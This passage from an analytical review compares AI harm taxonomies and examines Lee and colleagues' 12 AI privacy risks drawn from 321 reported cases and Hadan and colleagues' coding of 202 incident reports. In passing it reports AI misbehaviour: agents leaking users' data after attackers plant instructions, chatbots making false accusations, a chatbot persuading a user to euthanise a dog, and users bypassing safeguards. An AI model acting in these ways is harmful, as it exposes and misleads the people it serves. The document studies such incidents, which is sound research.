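It also separates tangible from intangible harm, partly because CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. For example, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress.

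Privacy and rights violations are both intangible harms. The general framework suggests a category for privacy, but the version CSET made for the AIID has only three categories of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. CSET chose these because they were fairly frequent, of interest to policymakers and relatively easy to assess. This version also drops the distinction between realised and potential intangible harm, since news reports rarely give enough detail to make it.

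A coder using the scheme can record a data leak as a rights violation, but can't distinguish it from a wrongful arrest or mark it as a near miss. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* count 43 incidents of unequal treatment by race. The scheme lacks the category needed for a similar count of privacy incidents.

The table applies the four taxonomies' definitions to three real cases described earlier to show more clearly how the taxonomies differ. A coder could dispute some of the results.

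| Case | 2022 language-model taxonomy | AIR 2024 | MIT domains | CSET's version for the AIID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake pornography of QTCinderella | Out of scope (images) | Non-consensual nudity | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Intangible harm, category unclear |
| Medical photographs in a training dataset | Out of scope (training) | Privacy violation involving health data | Compromise of privacy | Probably not an AI harm |
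| The Meta agent's leak in March 2026 | Misinformation causing material harm | Privacy violation | Compromise of privacy, or lack of capability | Possibly a rights violation |

Someone who searched only the privacy categories would miss the deepfake in all four.

### The case for starting from incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and colleagues make the same complaint about grounding. They add that the literature often doesn't establish who is affected or how harm arises, which makes it hard to decide which risks to tackle first. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (October 2025) similarly argues that prevention depends on understanding how AI leads to harm "in practice, rather than in theory".

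Taxonomies drafted from principles, law and literature can include categories with no documented cases. Half the risks in the 2022 language-model taxonomy had none when it was published, but the taxonomy labelled them. AIR 2024 has no such labels, so readers can't tell a combination of act and data type that occurs every week from one that nobody has ever seen. The MIT repository has a subdomain for the welfare of AI systems, where it is hard to say what would count as an incident. Empty categories do little harm in a checklist, but they do more if a company spreads its effort evenly across the list. Zeng and colleagues say, however, that firms don't usually try to address all 72 privacy risks separately.

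Cases that fit no category are a more serious problem, because a coder has to force them into one or leave them out. The 2022 taxonomy has no category for deepfake images. That was reasonable for a paper about text, but it shows how a decision about scope can exclude a harm that later becomes common. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators that draws on incidents, points to a related weakness. The work of Weidinger and colleagues emphasises harms to people who interact with a language model, but someone whose voice a scammer clones may never have used one.

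Drafted taxonomies cover more harms when they are combined. Li and colleagues started from a combination of earlier taxonomies, coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, and ended up with 41 types of harm. The only type new to the literature they had reviewed was "overburdening ecosystems", as when magazines received so many AI-generated stories that they closed their submission portals. This is good evidence that the earlier literature had missed few kinds of harm, but weaker evidence for drafting as a method. Coders who begin with a list tend to use it, and the privacy categories came from Lee and colleagues, who had built theirs from reported cases.

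Taxonomies can be too broad or too detailed. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) finds taxonomies like the DeepMind one too broad for assessing a particular product. For example, false information may be a high risk when someone asks about politics but a low one when they are writing fiction. Li and colleagues had to expand privacy into a whole category because two of their main sources treated it as a single harm. AIR 2024 has the opposite problem, with 72 privacy categories.

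It makes sense for a taxonomy to separate two harms if they need different remedies. Removing personal data from training text helps to prevent leaks, but a model may still infer someone's religion even if their data was not in that text. The DeepMind taxonomy separates these two risks, while the MIT repository puts them in one subdomain.

None of these taxonomies shows how often a harm happens. The MIT repository reports how many frameworks mention each risk, which doesn't measure the risk's importance. The mentions also aren't independent, because the collection includes both the 2022 taxonomy and closely related papers, and newer work such as *LLM Harms* borrows from it. AIR 2024 counts mentions in company policies. All the policies address privacy violations, but only Stability AI's specifically covers non-consensual nudity. That count reflects what companies chose to write down, and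 possibly which of them made image generators.

The critics are right about frequency, although incident counts are a poor substitute because of reporting bias. Their complaint about causes is less fair, since Weidinger and colleagues discuss how the harm arises for each observed risk, what evidence exists and what might reduce it. The MIT repository classifies causes explicitly, attributing 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest mixed or unclear. But those percentages come from how other frameworks presented the risks, not from investigations of events. Li and colleagues also find the scheme too coarse and object that it doesn't identify who is harmed.

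A subtler problem with AIR 2024 is that the company policies it draws on mostly list what users must not do. This directs attention to users' misconduct and away from companies' responsibility for their own decisions, such as which personal data to train on. DeepSeek and Baidu state in their disclaimers that users "bear all risks associated with using this Service". The government documents partly correct for this. The EU's data protection law, for example, also covers misuse of personal data by companies.

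### What cases can't supply

The best reply to the critics begins with the fact that incident databases tend to miss slow harms. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, citing the loss of critical thinking as an example. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of harm in AIID incidents, has the same limitation, and its example is people losing work to automation.

The 2022 taxonomy includes a harm of this sort under "exclusionary norms". A model might define a family as a married man and woman with a biological child, as if other families did not exist. One such answer would not be newsworthy. If the model repeated it to millions of people, it could make life harder for those who don't fit the definition, but a database would still have no event to record.

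Other harms stay hidden because those who know about them have reasons to keep quiet. Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, note that, without laws and reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to acknowledge problems that could cost them money or lead to lawsuits. If an insurer used a language model to guess which applicants were ill, researchers might wait years for the case to surface, but the DeepMind taxonomy already had a category for such inferences in 2021.

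Working from cases can even make privacy less visible. CSET's annotators had reviewed about 100 incidents, but privacy was still not on the final list for the AIID, partly because the selection favoured harms that were frequent in the database and easy to judge. These criteria are sensible for getting consistent data, but they count against harms that victims rarely notice and that leave little to observe.

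Principles can also identify harms before they happen. Several risks that were only anticipated in 2022 now have documented cases. The incidents that Li and colleagues coded include deepfake scams and court filings in which lawyers or litigants relied on information made up by AI without checking it. The Reddit user who treated a chatbot as a therapist is an example of confiding too much.

This record deserves some credit, but less than it might seem, because the 2022 paper gave no dates or probabilities. Its categories, such as AI helping scammers, were also so broad that some later event was likely to fit.

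A better example may be AIR 2024's category for "undue worker surveillance", which could cover the employee tracking behind Meta's June 2026 leak. The category came from Biden's executive order. No company policy in the study covered it, so a taxonomy drawn only from those policies would have lacked it. Because AIR 2024 also drew on law, it had the category two years before the leak and kept it after the order was revoked.

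An incident report can describe what happened, but deciding whether it was wrong requires a standard. The artist who found her medical photographs in a training dataset may have lost no money and suffered no physical injury. Her case is a privacy harm under the principle that people should control how others use their medical records. Even Lee and colleagues, who worked from reported cases, started with categories from the legal scholar Daniel Solove.

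Coding real incidents requires the same kind of judgement. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine. In the case of a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was mistaken and that the owner suffered badly. They needed some prior idea of what counts as harm to choose a worst case.

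It therefore seems reasonable to use principles to decide what to look for, and cases to decide what deserves attention first. But the principles also need scrutiny, because they reflect the values of whoever wrote them. Alongside child abuse and violations of privacy, AIR 2024 includes "subverting state power" and "damaging state interests", which come from Chinese rules. Zeng and colleagues recognise that enforcing some of these rules amounts to censorship. A chatbot response that helps someone criticise their government could fall into one of these categories, and whether it counted as a harm would depend on whose rule the coder accepted.

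## A privacy taxonomy built from 321 reported cases

Lee and colleagues used both principles and cases to build their taxonomy. They compared Solove's taxonomy of privacy, which predates modern AI, with 321 reported AI incidents and recorded what AI had changed. Their 12 categories cover deepfake pornography, which fell outside the privacy categories of the four taxonomies above.

### Solove's taxonomy of privacy

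In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2006) complained that nobody can articulate what privacy means, and he listed the activities that cause privacy problems instead of defining the term. His later book, *Understanding Privacy* (2008), explains this approach with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of "family resemblances". Solove thinks privacy problems, like members of a family, can resemble each other without all sharing any one feature.

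His list has 16 activities in four groups:

- Information collection: surveillance and interrogation
- Information processing: aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use and exclusion
- Information dissemination: breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation and distortion
- Invasion: intrusion and decisional interference

This list also rests partly on cases, but from courts rather than newspapers. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser reviewed more than 300 court cases and concluded that American law recognised four privacy wrongs: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising private facts, putting someone in a false light, and appropriating their name or likeness. Prosser looked only at torts, the wrongs for which a victim can sue, and Solove added constitutional law, evidentiary privileges, dozens of federal statutes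 and hundreds of state ones.

Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, explain that Solove included an activity in his taxonomy if society recognised it as a privacy problem, and that he often used the law as evidence of that recognition. They object that privacy then becomes whatever courts, officials and established scholars call privacy, which leaves open whose views should count. A similar objection applies to Lee and colleagues, who relied mainly on the AIAAIC repository's editors to decide which cases involved privacy.

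Garfinkel and Theofanos had already applied Solove's categories in *Non-Breach Privacy Events* to 44 noteworthy incidents that harmed people's privacy without any theft of data. Lee and colleagues also asked what AI contributed.

### From 1,049 cases to 321

On 16 August 2023 the AIAAIC repository held 1,049 cases, and its editors had labelled 364 of them as privacy issues. Two researchers read the linked sources for all 364. They kept a case if the technology reportedly used AI or an algorithm, someone had deployed it to real users, and it posed a privacy risk to those users. They kept 310 cases after removing 21 that didn't involve AI and 33 that didn't involve a privacy risk to users, such as complaints about bias or copyright.

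The researchers then drew a random sample of 69 of the 685 unlabelled cases and found privacy risks in 11, which brought the total to 321. All the risks in those 11 had already appeared in the labelled cases, so the researchers concluded that they had probably found every category in the repository.

The cases are real, but not all involve harm that happened. Some of the paper's own examples seem to fail its deployment test. Italy was still "on the verge of" installing facial recognition in football stadiums, and a model that supposedly told gay from straight people by their photographs came from academic research. Under the OECD's definitions, some of the cases would probably count as hazards rather than incidents.

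### The 12 risks

A single case can involve several risks. Clearview AI, for example, built a facial recognition system from three billion photographs that it had scraped from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites. Lee and colleagues discuss it under identification, because the company claims that its software can recognise people from a partial view of the face, and under exclusion, because the people in the photographs had no say. (The dispute over Clearview continues. OECD's *Clearview AI Faces Criminal Complaint in Europe for Illegal Facial Recognition Practices* (2025) records a complaint alleging that the company broke EU data protection law.)

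Because of this overlap, the counts in the table add up to 820, or about 2.6 risks per case.

| Risk | Meaning | Example | Cases | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording someone's activities | A school safety tool, Gaggle, monitored students' emails, documents and social media | 150 | Exacerbated 134, unchanged 16 |
| Identification | Linking data to a person's identity | A Chinese carmaker used facial recognition cameras on customers in its shops | 124 | Created |
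| Aggregation | Combining data about someone to infer more than the data state | A start-up scanned babysitters' social media posts to predict drug abuse and bullying | 49 | Created |
| Physiognomy | Inferring personality, emotions or social traits from physical attributes | Lenders and insurers used software that judged people's honesty from their voices | 27 | Created |
| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | An AI company used photographs from the dating site OkCupid to build a service that estimated age, sex and race | 39 | Exacerbated 33, unchanged 6 |
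| Exclusion | Failing to give people notice of how their data is used, or control over it | An artist found her medical photographs in the LAION training dataset | 149 | Exacerbated 73, unchanged 76 |
| Insecurity | Protecting data carelessly against leaks and improper access | A chatbot, Lee Luda, revealed names and home addresses from its training conversations | 17 | Exacerbated 5, unchanged 12 |
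| Exposure | Revealing intimate matters that society teaches people to conceal | Software "undressed" people in photographs without their consent | 17 | Created |
| Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about someone | Users of a voice generator made celebrities appear to utter racist remarks | 20 | Created |
| Disclosure | Revealing or improperly sharing personal data | Britain's National Health Service shared 1.6 million patients' records with Google to develop a model | 45 | Created 14, exacerbated 14, unchanged 17 |
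| Increased accessibility | Making potentially sensitive data easier for more people to obtain | A public research dataset contained almost 70,000 OkCupid users' details | 23 | Exacerbated |
| Intrusion | Disturbing someone's solitude in physical space | Ring doorbells captured the activities of neighbours | 160 | Exacerbated 154, unchanged 6 |

Intrusion, surveillance, exclusion and identification make up 71% of the total. Many of these cases involve cameras or facial recognition, which journalists covered heavily in the years before chatbots became popular. The researchers left out leaks that had nothing to do with AI, so the low figure for insecurity doesn't mean that leaks are rare.

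### Did AI create the risk?

For each risk in each case, the researchers asked what had caused it and chose one of three answers:

- AI created the risk if its capabilities or requirements fundamentally enabled it, as with deepfake pornography.
- AI exacerbated the risk if the root cause lay elsewhere but AI increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity.
- AI did not meaningfully change the risk if the same thing would have happened anyway. Hackers who broke into Verkada's security cameras, for example, exploited poor operational security, even though the cameras could recognise faces.

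"Requirements" mostly means data, which makes the test broad. Unlike the AIID's test, it would probably cover Meta's employee-tracking leak of June 2026.

AI created or exacerbated at least one risk in 298 of the 321 cases, or 93%. The 321 cases involved 820 risks in total. AI created about 251 of these, exacerbated 436 and left 133 unchanged, so it changed 84%. More than half of the unchanged risks are exclusion, where a company used people's data without telling them, as it could have done with any software.

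The high share also results partly from how the cases were selected. They come from a collection of AI controversies, and the researchers removed those that didn't involve AI. The figure therefore can't show how often adding AI to an ordinary product changes its privacy risks.

The boundary between risks that AI creates and risks it exacerbates is less secure. The paper defines "exacerbate" using the example of identifying people from low-quality images, but its findings list the same ability among the new identification risks that AI creates. It also treats greater scale as a sign of exacerbation in some categories and of creation in others. Moving identification and aggregation to "exacerbated" would cut the number of created risks from 251 to 78. The coders agreed closely on which risks were present, but they settled AI's role by discussing each case, so it is unknown whether independent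 coders would classify that role the same way.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, Solove (2025) warns against "AI exceptionalism". He argues that AI mostly combines and intensifies old privacy problems, and that treating AI's privacy problems as unique would distract lawmakers from the weaknesses of existing privacy law. Most of the evidence in Lee and colleagues' study fits that view. They found only one category that Solove's original list lacked, and when they write that AI creates new types of identification risk, they mean new forms of an old problem.

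### What the cases changed in Solove's list

That category is physiognomy, named after the discredited practice of judging character from appearance. Lee and colleagues separate it from aggregation because people have some chance of controlling the facts that aggregation combines, such as their purchases, but can't easily control their face or voice. They also regard physiognomic inferences as unfounded.

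In a 2025 article, Solove instead treats AI inference in general as a form of aggregation, and notes that inferences can cause harm whether they are right or wrong. A separate category is still useful, because better data protection won't fix a system that claims to detect criminals from their faces. But the category is wider than its name suggests, since it includes estimating age from a photograph, which is not a pseudoscience.

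The researchers also merged appropriation, which means using someone's identity to serve another person's aims, into distortion. The two risks always occurred together in the sample, typically because someone had imitated a real person's face or voice to spread something false. Lee and colleagues accept that either could occur alone, but merged them to keep the taxonomy close to real incidents.

The merger of false light and appropriation probably reflects the sample more than how these harms occur in general. Prosser kept the two apart after reading over 300 court cases, while the merged category contains only 20 cases. Even if those 20 were a random sample with no exceptions, exceptions could still make up about 14% of all such incidents (the 95% upper bound).

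At least one exception predated the researchers' snapshot. Four months earlier, in April 2023, the *Washington Post* reported that ChatGPT had falsely described a law professor as a sexual harasser. That is distortion, but nobody had used the professor's identity for their own ends. Either the case was not among the 321 or the coders interpreted it differently.

Appropriation can also occur without distortion. An advertiser could use an AI copy of a singer's voice without the singer's consent but clearly label it as AI, so that nobody is deceived. One of the paper's cases comes close to this. A documentary used an artificial version of the late Anthony Bourdain's voice for lines that the filmmaker had no recording of. Whether this misled viewers about Bourdain depends on the lines, but the film used his voice either way. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, puts lack of consent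 first by listing "nonconsensual use" of a person's likeness, although the harm it describes is still disinformation.

The merger causes little trouble for false claims, which fit the broad definition of distortion, but it leaves no obvious place among the 12 risks for an honest but unauthorised imitation. Separate labels would have added little work, and a coder could have applied both when a case involved both harms.

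Four of Solove's categories had no cases: interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality and decisional interference (unwanted influence over someone's choices). Lee and colleagues left them out of the 12 but suggest watching for future cases.

The absence of breach of confidentiality depends partly on its definition. Lee and colleagues limit it to one person betraying another's confidence. A law school chart of Solove's scheme, *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, defines it more widely, as breaking a promise to keep someone's information confidential. One case in the sample would fit that wider definition. Flo, a period-tracking app, allegedly shared customers' data with Facebook after promising to keep it private, and Lee and colleagues put the case under exposure. A category can therefore be empty because of how the codebook defines it, even when the harm has occurred and been reported.

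Interrogation may be the most likely of the four to gain cases. Lee and colleagues imagined chatbots that draw information out of people in conversation, and *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) warns that the conversational style of AI "seduces" users into sharing too much. But a clear case would need a chatbot that pressed a user for information, because a user who volunteers a secret has not been questioned.

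### What privacy-preserving techniques leave out

Companies often describe an AI system as "privacy-preserving" if it uses differential privacy or federated learning. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the resulting model is much the same with or without any one person's data. Under its strictest form, removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Federated learning trains a model across many devices or organisations without collecting their raw data in one place.

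Lee and colleagues find that both address only some of the processing risks. For example, a developer could use federated learning to build a system that supposedly recognises criminals by their faces. The raw photographs might never leave their original devices, but the system would still make baseless judgements about people, possibly without their knowledge.

These techniques have clear limits even for insecurity, where they ought to help most. The paper describes four of the five cases in which AI made insecurity worse. Differential privacy could have helped with two, the Lee Luda chatbot and face generators that could be made to reveal their training images. It would not have helped when Google left messages in its Allo app without end-to-end encryption so that its AI could read them. It also would not have helped when gig workers hired by iRobot to label photographs from its household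 robots leaked the images.

Auditing software such as Privacy Meter measures some kinds of leakage, but only after a company has collected the data and trained the model. Ethics checklists cover more of the development process, but tend to treat privacy as a single item and rely on developers to think of the specific risks.

Research has concentrated on problems that technical methods can address. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with models memorising training data or with cryptographic protection against leaks of chats. The 321 cases give good reason to study the other risks more, although incident counts can't prove that the current emphasis is wrong, because people rarely find out that a model has memorised their data.

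### Chatbots and agents since 2023

*Shaping the future*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, picked out the taxonomy of 12 risks from several attempts to map AI privacy risks, and *Privy* (2025) presents a design tool based on it. But its sample of cases ends less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and researchers have since proposed categories for newer systems.

Mireshghallah and Li describe five kinds of incident involving language models:

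- A model repeats personal data from its training text.
- Chats leak from a provider, or a user agrees to their collection without understanding the terms.
- An agent passes on a user's chats or documents, for example because an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads.
- A model infers facts such as age or location from material that does not state them.
- A model searches the web and gathers scattered facts about someone.

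Lee and colleagues' categories can cover most of these, mainly under insecurity, exclusion and aggregation. The newer scheme also considers who sees the data and what role the model plays. The model may play no direct part in the second kind of incident, as when more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became visible through public links. In the fifth kind, the model works as a search engine. Mireshghallah and Li describe how ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. Removing the name from the model's training data would not have stopped the tool from finding it.

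*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studies this last danger with a tool that simulates an informed attacker and measures how much the attacker can learn about a person from public data. The taxonomy's aggregation category already covers this harm, but the likely culprit has changed. In many older cases, a government or company had to build a special system, whereas now anyone with a capable agent can attempt to profile someone.

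Some newer taxonomies give training and prompts their own categories. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) had to add "Model Training" to an established scheme for classifying website privacy policies. *AI Risk Atlas* lists personal information in a prompt as a separate risk. Lee and colleagues instead divide training problems among secondary use, exclusion and other categories, according to what happened to the person's data. Their approach is better for describing a harm, but a developer may find it easier to check a system stage by stage.

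AI agents are harder to fit into the taxonomy because data passes through so many places. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, point out that an agent can leak information through its database queries, intermediate results, stored memory and messages to other agents, even if its final answer reveals nothing. They find that protection is weakest against two risks. The first is that separately harmless pieces of information reveal something sensitive when combined, and the second is that someone can infer sensitive information across several sessions. Of the governance mechanisms they surveyed, only information-flow control, which restricts where data may travel, covers both. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse when one agent handles both a person's private life and their work.

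The Meta agent's leak of March 2026 would probably count as insecurity under Lee and colleagues' taxonomy. In their sample, AI exacerbated insecurity but never created it. However, a coder could reasonably say that AI created the insecurity in this case, because the leak began with the agent's advice.

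## Taxonomies that record causes, responsible parties and consequences

*AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) sorts 150 AIID incidents by eight ethical issues, such as privacy and racial discrimination, and by 13 areas of application, such as self-driving cars. It derives these categories from the cases, but does not systematically record who was responsible for an incident, how it came to light or what happened afterwards.

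In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) recorded the causes, responsible parties and consequences described in 202 reports of privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. They criticise most earlier frameworks, including Lee and colleagues' 12 privacy risks, for listing types of risk without the circumstances. They argue that preventing further incidents requires knowing what caused earlier ones and who could have stopped them.

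### Choosing and coding the reports

The reports came from the AIAAIC repository. On 23 September 2024 it held 622 reports dated 2023 or 2024. The researchers retrieved 126 with a privacy label and 84 with an ethics label, removed 11 duplicates, and added six reports that appeared by the start of November. They were left with 202 after dropping three that only described the creation or deployment of an AI system, with no verified harm, risk or public concern.

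(The counts in this section come from the March 2025 preprint. Two of its intermediate totals are one too high, and it mentions 14 incident types in one place but lists 13. Hadan and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, and the new abstract still gives 202 cases.)

Two researchers coded the reports. They began by separately reading the same random batch of 33, writing codes for what they found, and meeting to compare. They repeated this with a new batch each week for five weeks, settling disagreements and revising the codes as they went. They had chosen the main headings in advance: incident type, cause, responsible entity, source of disclosure and consequence. Most of the categories under each heading came from the reports.

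The 13 incident types belong to four stages in the life of an AI system. A report can have several types, so the counts for the types add up to more than 202.

| Stage | Reports | Incident types |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 29 (14%) | Reuse of personal data to train AI (28); problematic training dataset (1) |
| Deployment | 62 (31%) | Reuse of personal data for AI features (32); false, unexpected or disappointing AI behaviour (20); deliberate bypassing of safeguards (6); data breach (3); unauthorised sale of user data (3) |
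| Application | 124 (61%) | Non-consensual imagery, impersonation or fake content (78); problematic implementation (30); use of unlawful or problematic tools (17); deanonymisation, stalking or harassment (9) |
| User communication | 10 (5%) | Public figures spreading misleading AI content (8); unclear user agreements and policies (2) |

Fake or non-consensual content is by far the largest type, at 39% of reports, and also the broadest. It includes nude images that students made of their classmates, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and a travel company's advertisement that used a model's likeness without her consent. A school, a stock exchange and an advertising regulator would need different remedies for these cases. Yet the researchers kept them in one type, while splitting the reuse of personal data into two because reuse for training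 and reuse for features happen at different stages.

Deployment and application are hard to tell apart. The paper puts a chatbot's false accusations under deployment, and puts Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, under application. Yet both the chatbot and Recall are finished products that people use. It seems safer to combine the two stages and conclude that most of the reported incidents arose after training.

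Even that conclusion depends partly on what outsiders can see. Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that public reports rarely cover what happens inside a company before release. Their taxonomy has no stage for planning or design, because the early incidents they found were mostly about training data. Their 14% figure is therefore not evidence that early stages are safe.

### One case under five headings

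In a case from April 2023, the privacy commissioner of British Columbia found that the retailer Canadian Tire had illegally used facial recognition in its stores to collect images and videos of customers. The scheme describes it as follows:

- **Incident type:** use of an unlawful or problematic AI tool, at the application stage.
- **Cause:** probably a lack of informed consent and transparency, since the repository's headline calls the use covert, together with legal non-compliance.
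- **Responsible entity:** an AI-adopting organisation, because Canadian Tire used the technology in its own business.
- **Source of disclosure:** legal authorities, a category that includes privacy commissioners.
- **Consequence:** an investigation by legal authorities.

The codes for type, disclosure and consequence are the paper's own, while those for cause and responsibility follow from its definitions. The consequence code looks wrong. The paper reserves it for cases where an authority has announced an investigation but no clear violation is yet apparent, but according to its codebook, the commissioner found illegal use. Someone counting outcomes would therefore count this case as a pending inquiry instead of a finding against the company.

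A second case shows why the extra headings are useful. Employees of Amazon's Ring had unrestricted access to customers' security cameras, and some watched and downloaded videos of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Hadan and colleagues attribute the case partly to a threat from employees, and hold the company partly responsible for failing to control their access. Ring responded by deleting old data and tightening its internal procedures. A list of privacy risks might put this case close to Canadian Tire's, since both involve a company's cameras and people who had not agreed to how it used their images. But access controls would have done little for Canadian Tire's customers, who objected to the shops scanning their faces at all.

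### Who reveals incidents

Outsiders revealed most of the 202 incidents. Victims and members of the public were a source in 76 (38%), the media in 49 (24%), legal authorities in 46 (23%), and researchers or fact-checkers in 22 (11%). Whistleblowers accounted for three and friendly hackers for two.

AI developers revealed only six incidents (3%), including one in which ChatGPT imitated users' voices without permission. Organisations that use AI revealed four. Holders of large datasets, such as social media platforms, revealed three, though not necessarily as admissions of wrongdoing. One of these concerned Meta's lawsuit against Voyager Labs, a predictive policing firm, for scraping data from Meta's platforms.

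Hadan and colleagues may well be right that developers and adopters report too little, but the 3% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The AIAAIC repository contains only cases that became public, so it would miss a leak that a company reported privately to a regulator. It also includes cases the developer may never find out about, such as a teenager using an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. A real disclosure rate would be the number of incidents that companies revealed divided by the number they knew about, and nobody outside the companies has the second number.

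### What the coders counted as causes

Organisational causes appear in 117 reports (58%), human causes in 69 (34%) and technical causes in 25 (12%). The most common single cause is a lack of informed consent or transparency (81 reports), followed by deliberate abuse of AI tools (54), legal non-compliance (32) and poor business ethics (22). (The preprint's text gives the share for business ethics as 3%, but its table has the correct figure, 11%.) In 15 reports the coders found no information about the cause.

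This usefully corrects the idea that privacy incidents are mainly software faults. However, "cause" has several meanings here. An AI error is a mechanism, because it explains how a chatbot produced a false statement. Legal non-compliance is a judgement about conduct, and does not explain why the company broke the law. The company might have misunderstood the rules or decided that a fine was worth paying, and the two cases would need different treatment.

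Another category, lack of trust in AI, covers six incidents attributed to public scepticism. In one, South Korea delayed its plan for AI-powered textbooks after more than 56,000 parents opposed it, citing concerns about their children's development and well-being. No child is known to have been harmed. It seems odd to classify the parents' distrust as the cause of an incident, because their opposition may have prevented one.

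One of the paper's causal claims goes well beyond its data. Hadan and colleagues write that false AI output often comes from developers' decisions to use problematic training data. Yet they coded only one of the 202 reports as involving a problematic dataset, and that report didn't explain how the problem came about.

The researchers coded responsibility separately from cause. They held AI developers and their partners responsible in 67 reports (33%), malicious people in 51 (25%), organisations using AI in 38 (19%) and government bodies using it in 20 (10%). Several parties can share responsibility. In 11 cases of fake or non-consensual content, the researchers also held the developer responsible, for instance because it had encouraged users to make deepfakes of real people.

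In 14 reports, the algorithm itself was named as the responsible party. That may describe where an error came from, but naming the company that built or released the algorithm would be more useful for prevention, because a company can be fined or asked to change its testing procedures.

### What happened afterwards

Public backlash or concern followed 91 incidents (45%). Legal action or a penalty followed 42 (21%), developers took protective measures in 20 (10%), and someone restricted or abandoned an AI system in 17 (8%). Counting investigations and help from third parties as well, 74 incidents (37%) led to some kind of sanction or correction.

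Hadan and colleagues find this low figure concerning. There are reasons to think it is too low, and others to think it is too high. The researchers finished their analysis on 1 November 2024, when some of the incidents were only weeks old, so later fines and lawsuits are missing. On the other hand, a regulator's action is often what makes a case public in the first place, as with Canadian Tire. Harms that no authority ever looked into are less likely to be in the sample. The 21% also includes arrests and school expulsions, so the share in which a company faced legal consequences is smaller. (Larger studies of accountability and repair have since appeared, among them *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).)

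The coders found concrete harm in 90 reports, or 45%. The researchers interpret this as a shift from the harms emphasised in earlier literature, such as job losses, to reputational and operational consequences for companies. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because they deliberately included controversies and official investigations alongside confirmed harms, which lowers the share with concrete harm whether or not the harms themselves have changed. To find a shift, they would have needed an earlier sample chosen in the same way.

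### Principles in the selection of cases

Hadan and colleagues, who present their taxonomy as grounded in real incidents, included only reports that fitted definitions from earlier work. A privacy incident had to create or amplify one of Lee and colleagues' 12 privacy risks. An ethics incident had to violate one of 11 principles that earlier researchers had drawn from public and private guidelines.

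The repository's editors did more of the selecting than the researchers did. The editors' labels reduced 622 reports to about 200, while the researchers' screening removed only three. The labels also missed relevant cases, since 12 of the 20 unlabelled reports that the researchers checked met their definitions. Two layers of prior judgement therefore separated the events from the taxonomy.

The rule for selecting cases affects some findings more than others, and it affects the finding on consent a lot. Hadan and colleagues selected cases using Lee and colleagues' definitions of risks, two of which, secondary use and exclusion, already involve a lack of consent, notice or control. They then found that a lack of consent or transparency was behind 25 of the 28 incidents of reuse for training and 24 of the 32 incidents of reuse for features. Much of that result follows from the definitions. The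 81 cases caused by a lack of consent or transparency also make up most of the 117 with organisational causes, so the headline figure of 58% is partly a product of the selection rule.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison with earlier literature. The researchers report that their taxonomy captures incidents that others had identified or hypothesised. Since they used definitions from that literature to choose the cases, a good match was likely. An event that seemed harmful but fitted none of the 12 risks or 11 principles would have been left out. Such events may be rare because the principles are broad, but the study can't measure how often they occur.

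This criticism applies much less to the findings on disclosure. Victims and the public revealed more than seven times as many incidents as developers and adopters combined. The researchers could learn that only from the reports, because no list of privacy risks or ethical principles implies that ratio, even roughly. They can also point to at least one report for each of their 13 types, which Zeng and colleagues can't do for the 314 risks in AIR 2024.

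Stating such criteria openly is better than leaving them implicit. Wei and Zhou had no preconceived categories, but they still had to decide which events were "ethics incidents" before analysing 150 of them, and they report little about how they did so beyond choosing cases with detailed information. Hadan and colleagues state their 23 criteria, so readers can disagree with them or repeat the study with different ones. Their taxonomy is empirically grounded in a narrower sense than claimed, because the cases determined much of what it records about each incident, but the definition of an incident depended in large part on principles.

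### Who is harmed by generative AI

Li and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, also recorded how incidents arise, but focused on the people harmed. They combined the AIID and the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

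For each incident, two researchers recorded the kind of output (such as text or video), up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every "sociotechnical failure mode" that contributed. A failure mode is a way that a system, its makers, its users or the surrounding institutions cause harm. The researchers coded a random tenth of the incidents for practice, then coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

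The researchers based their starting list of harms on a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and on *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, which itself draws on documented incidents. For failure modes, they started with an existing list of engineering failures. Many incidents didn't fit that list because the problem was how people had used the system, so the researchers added categories for use.

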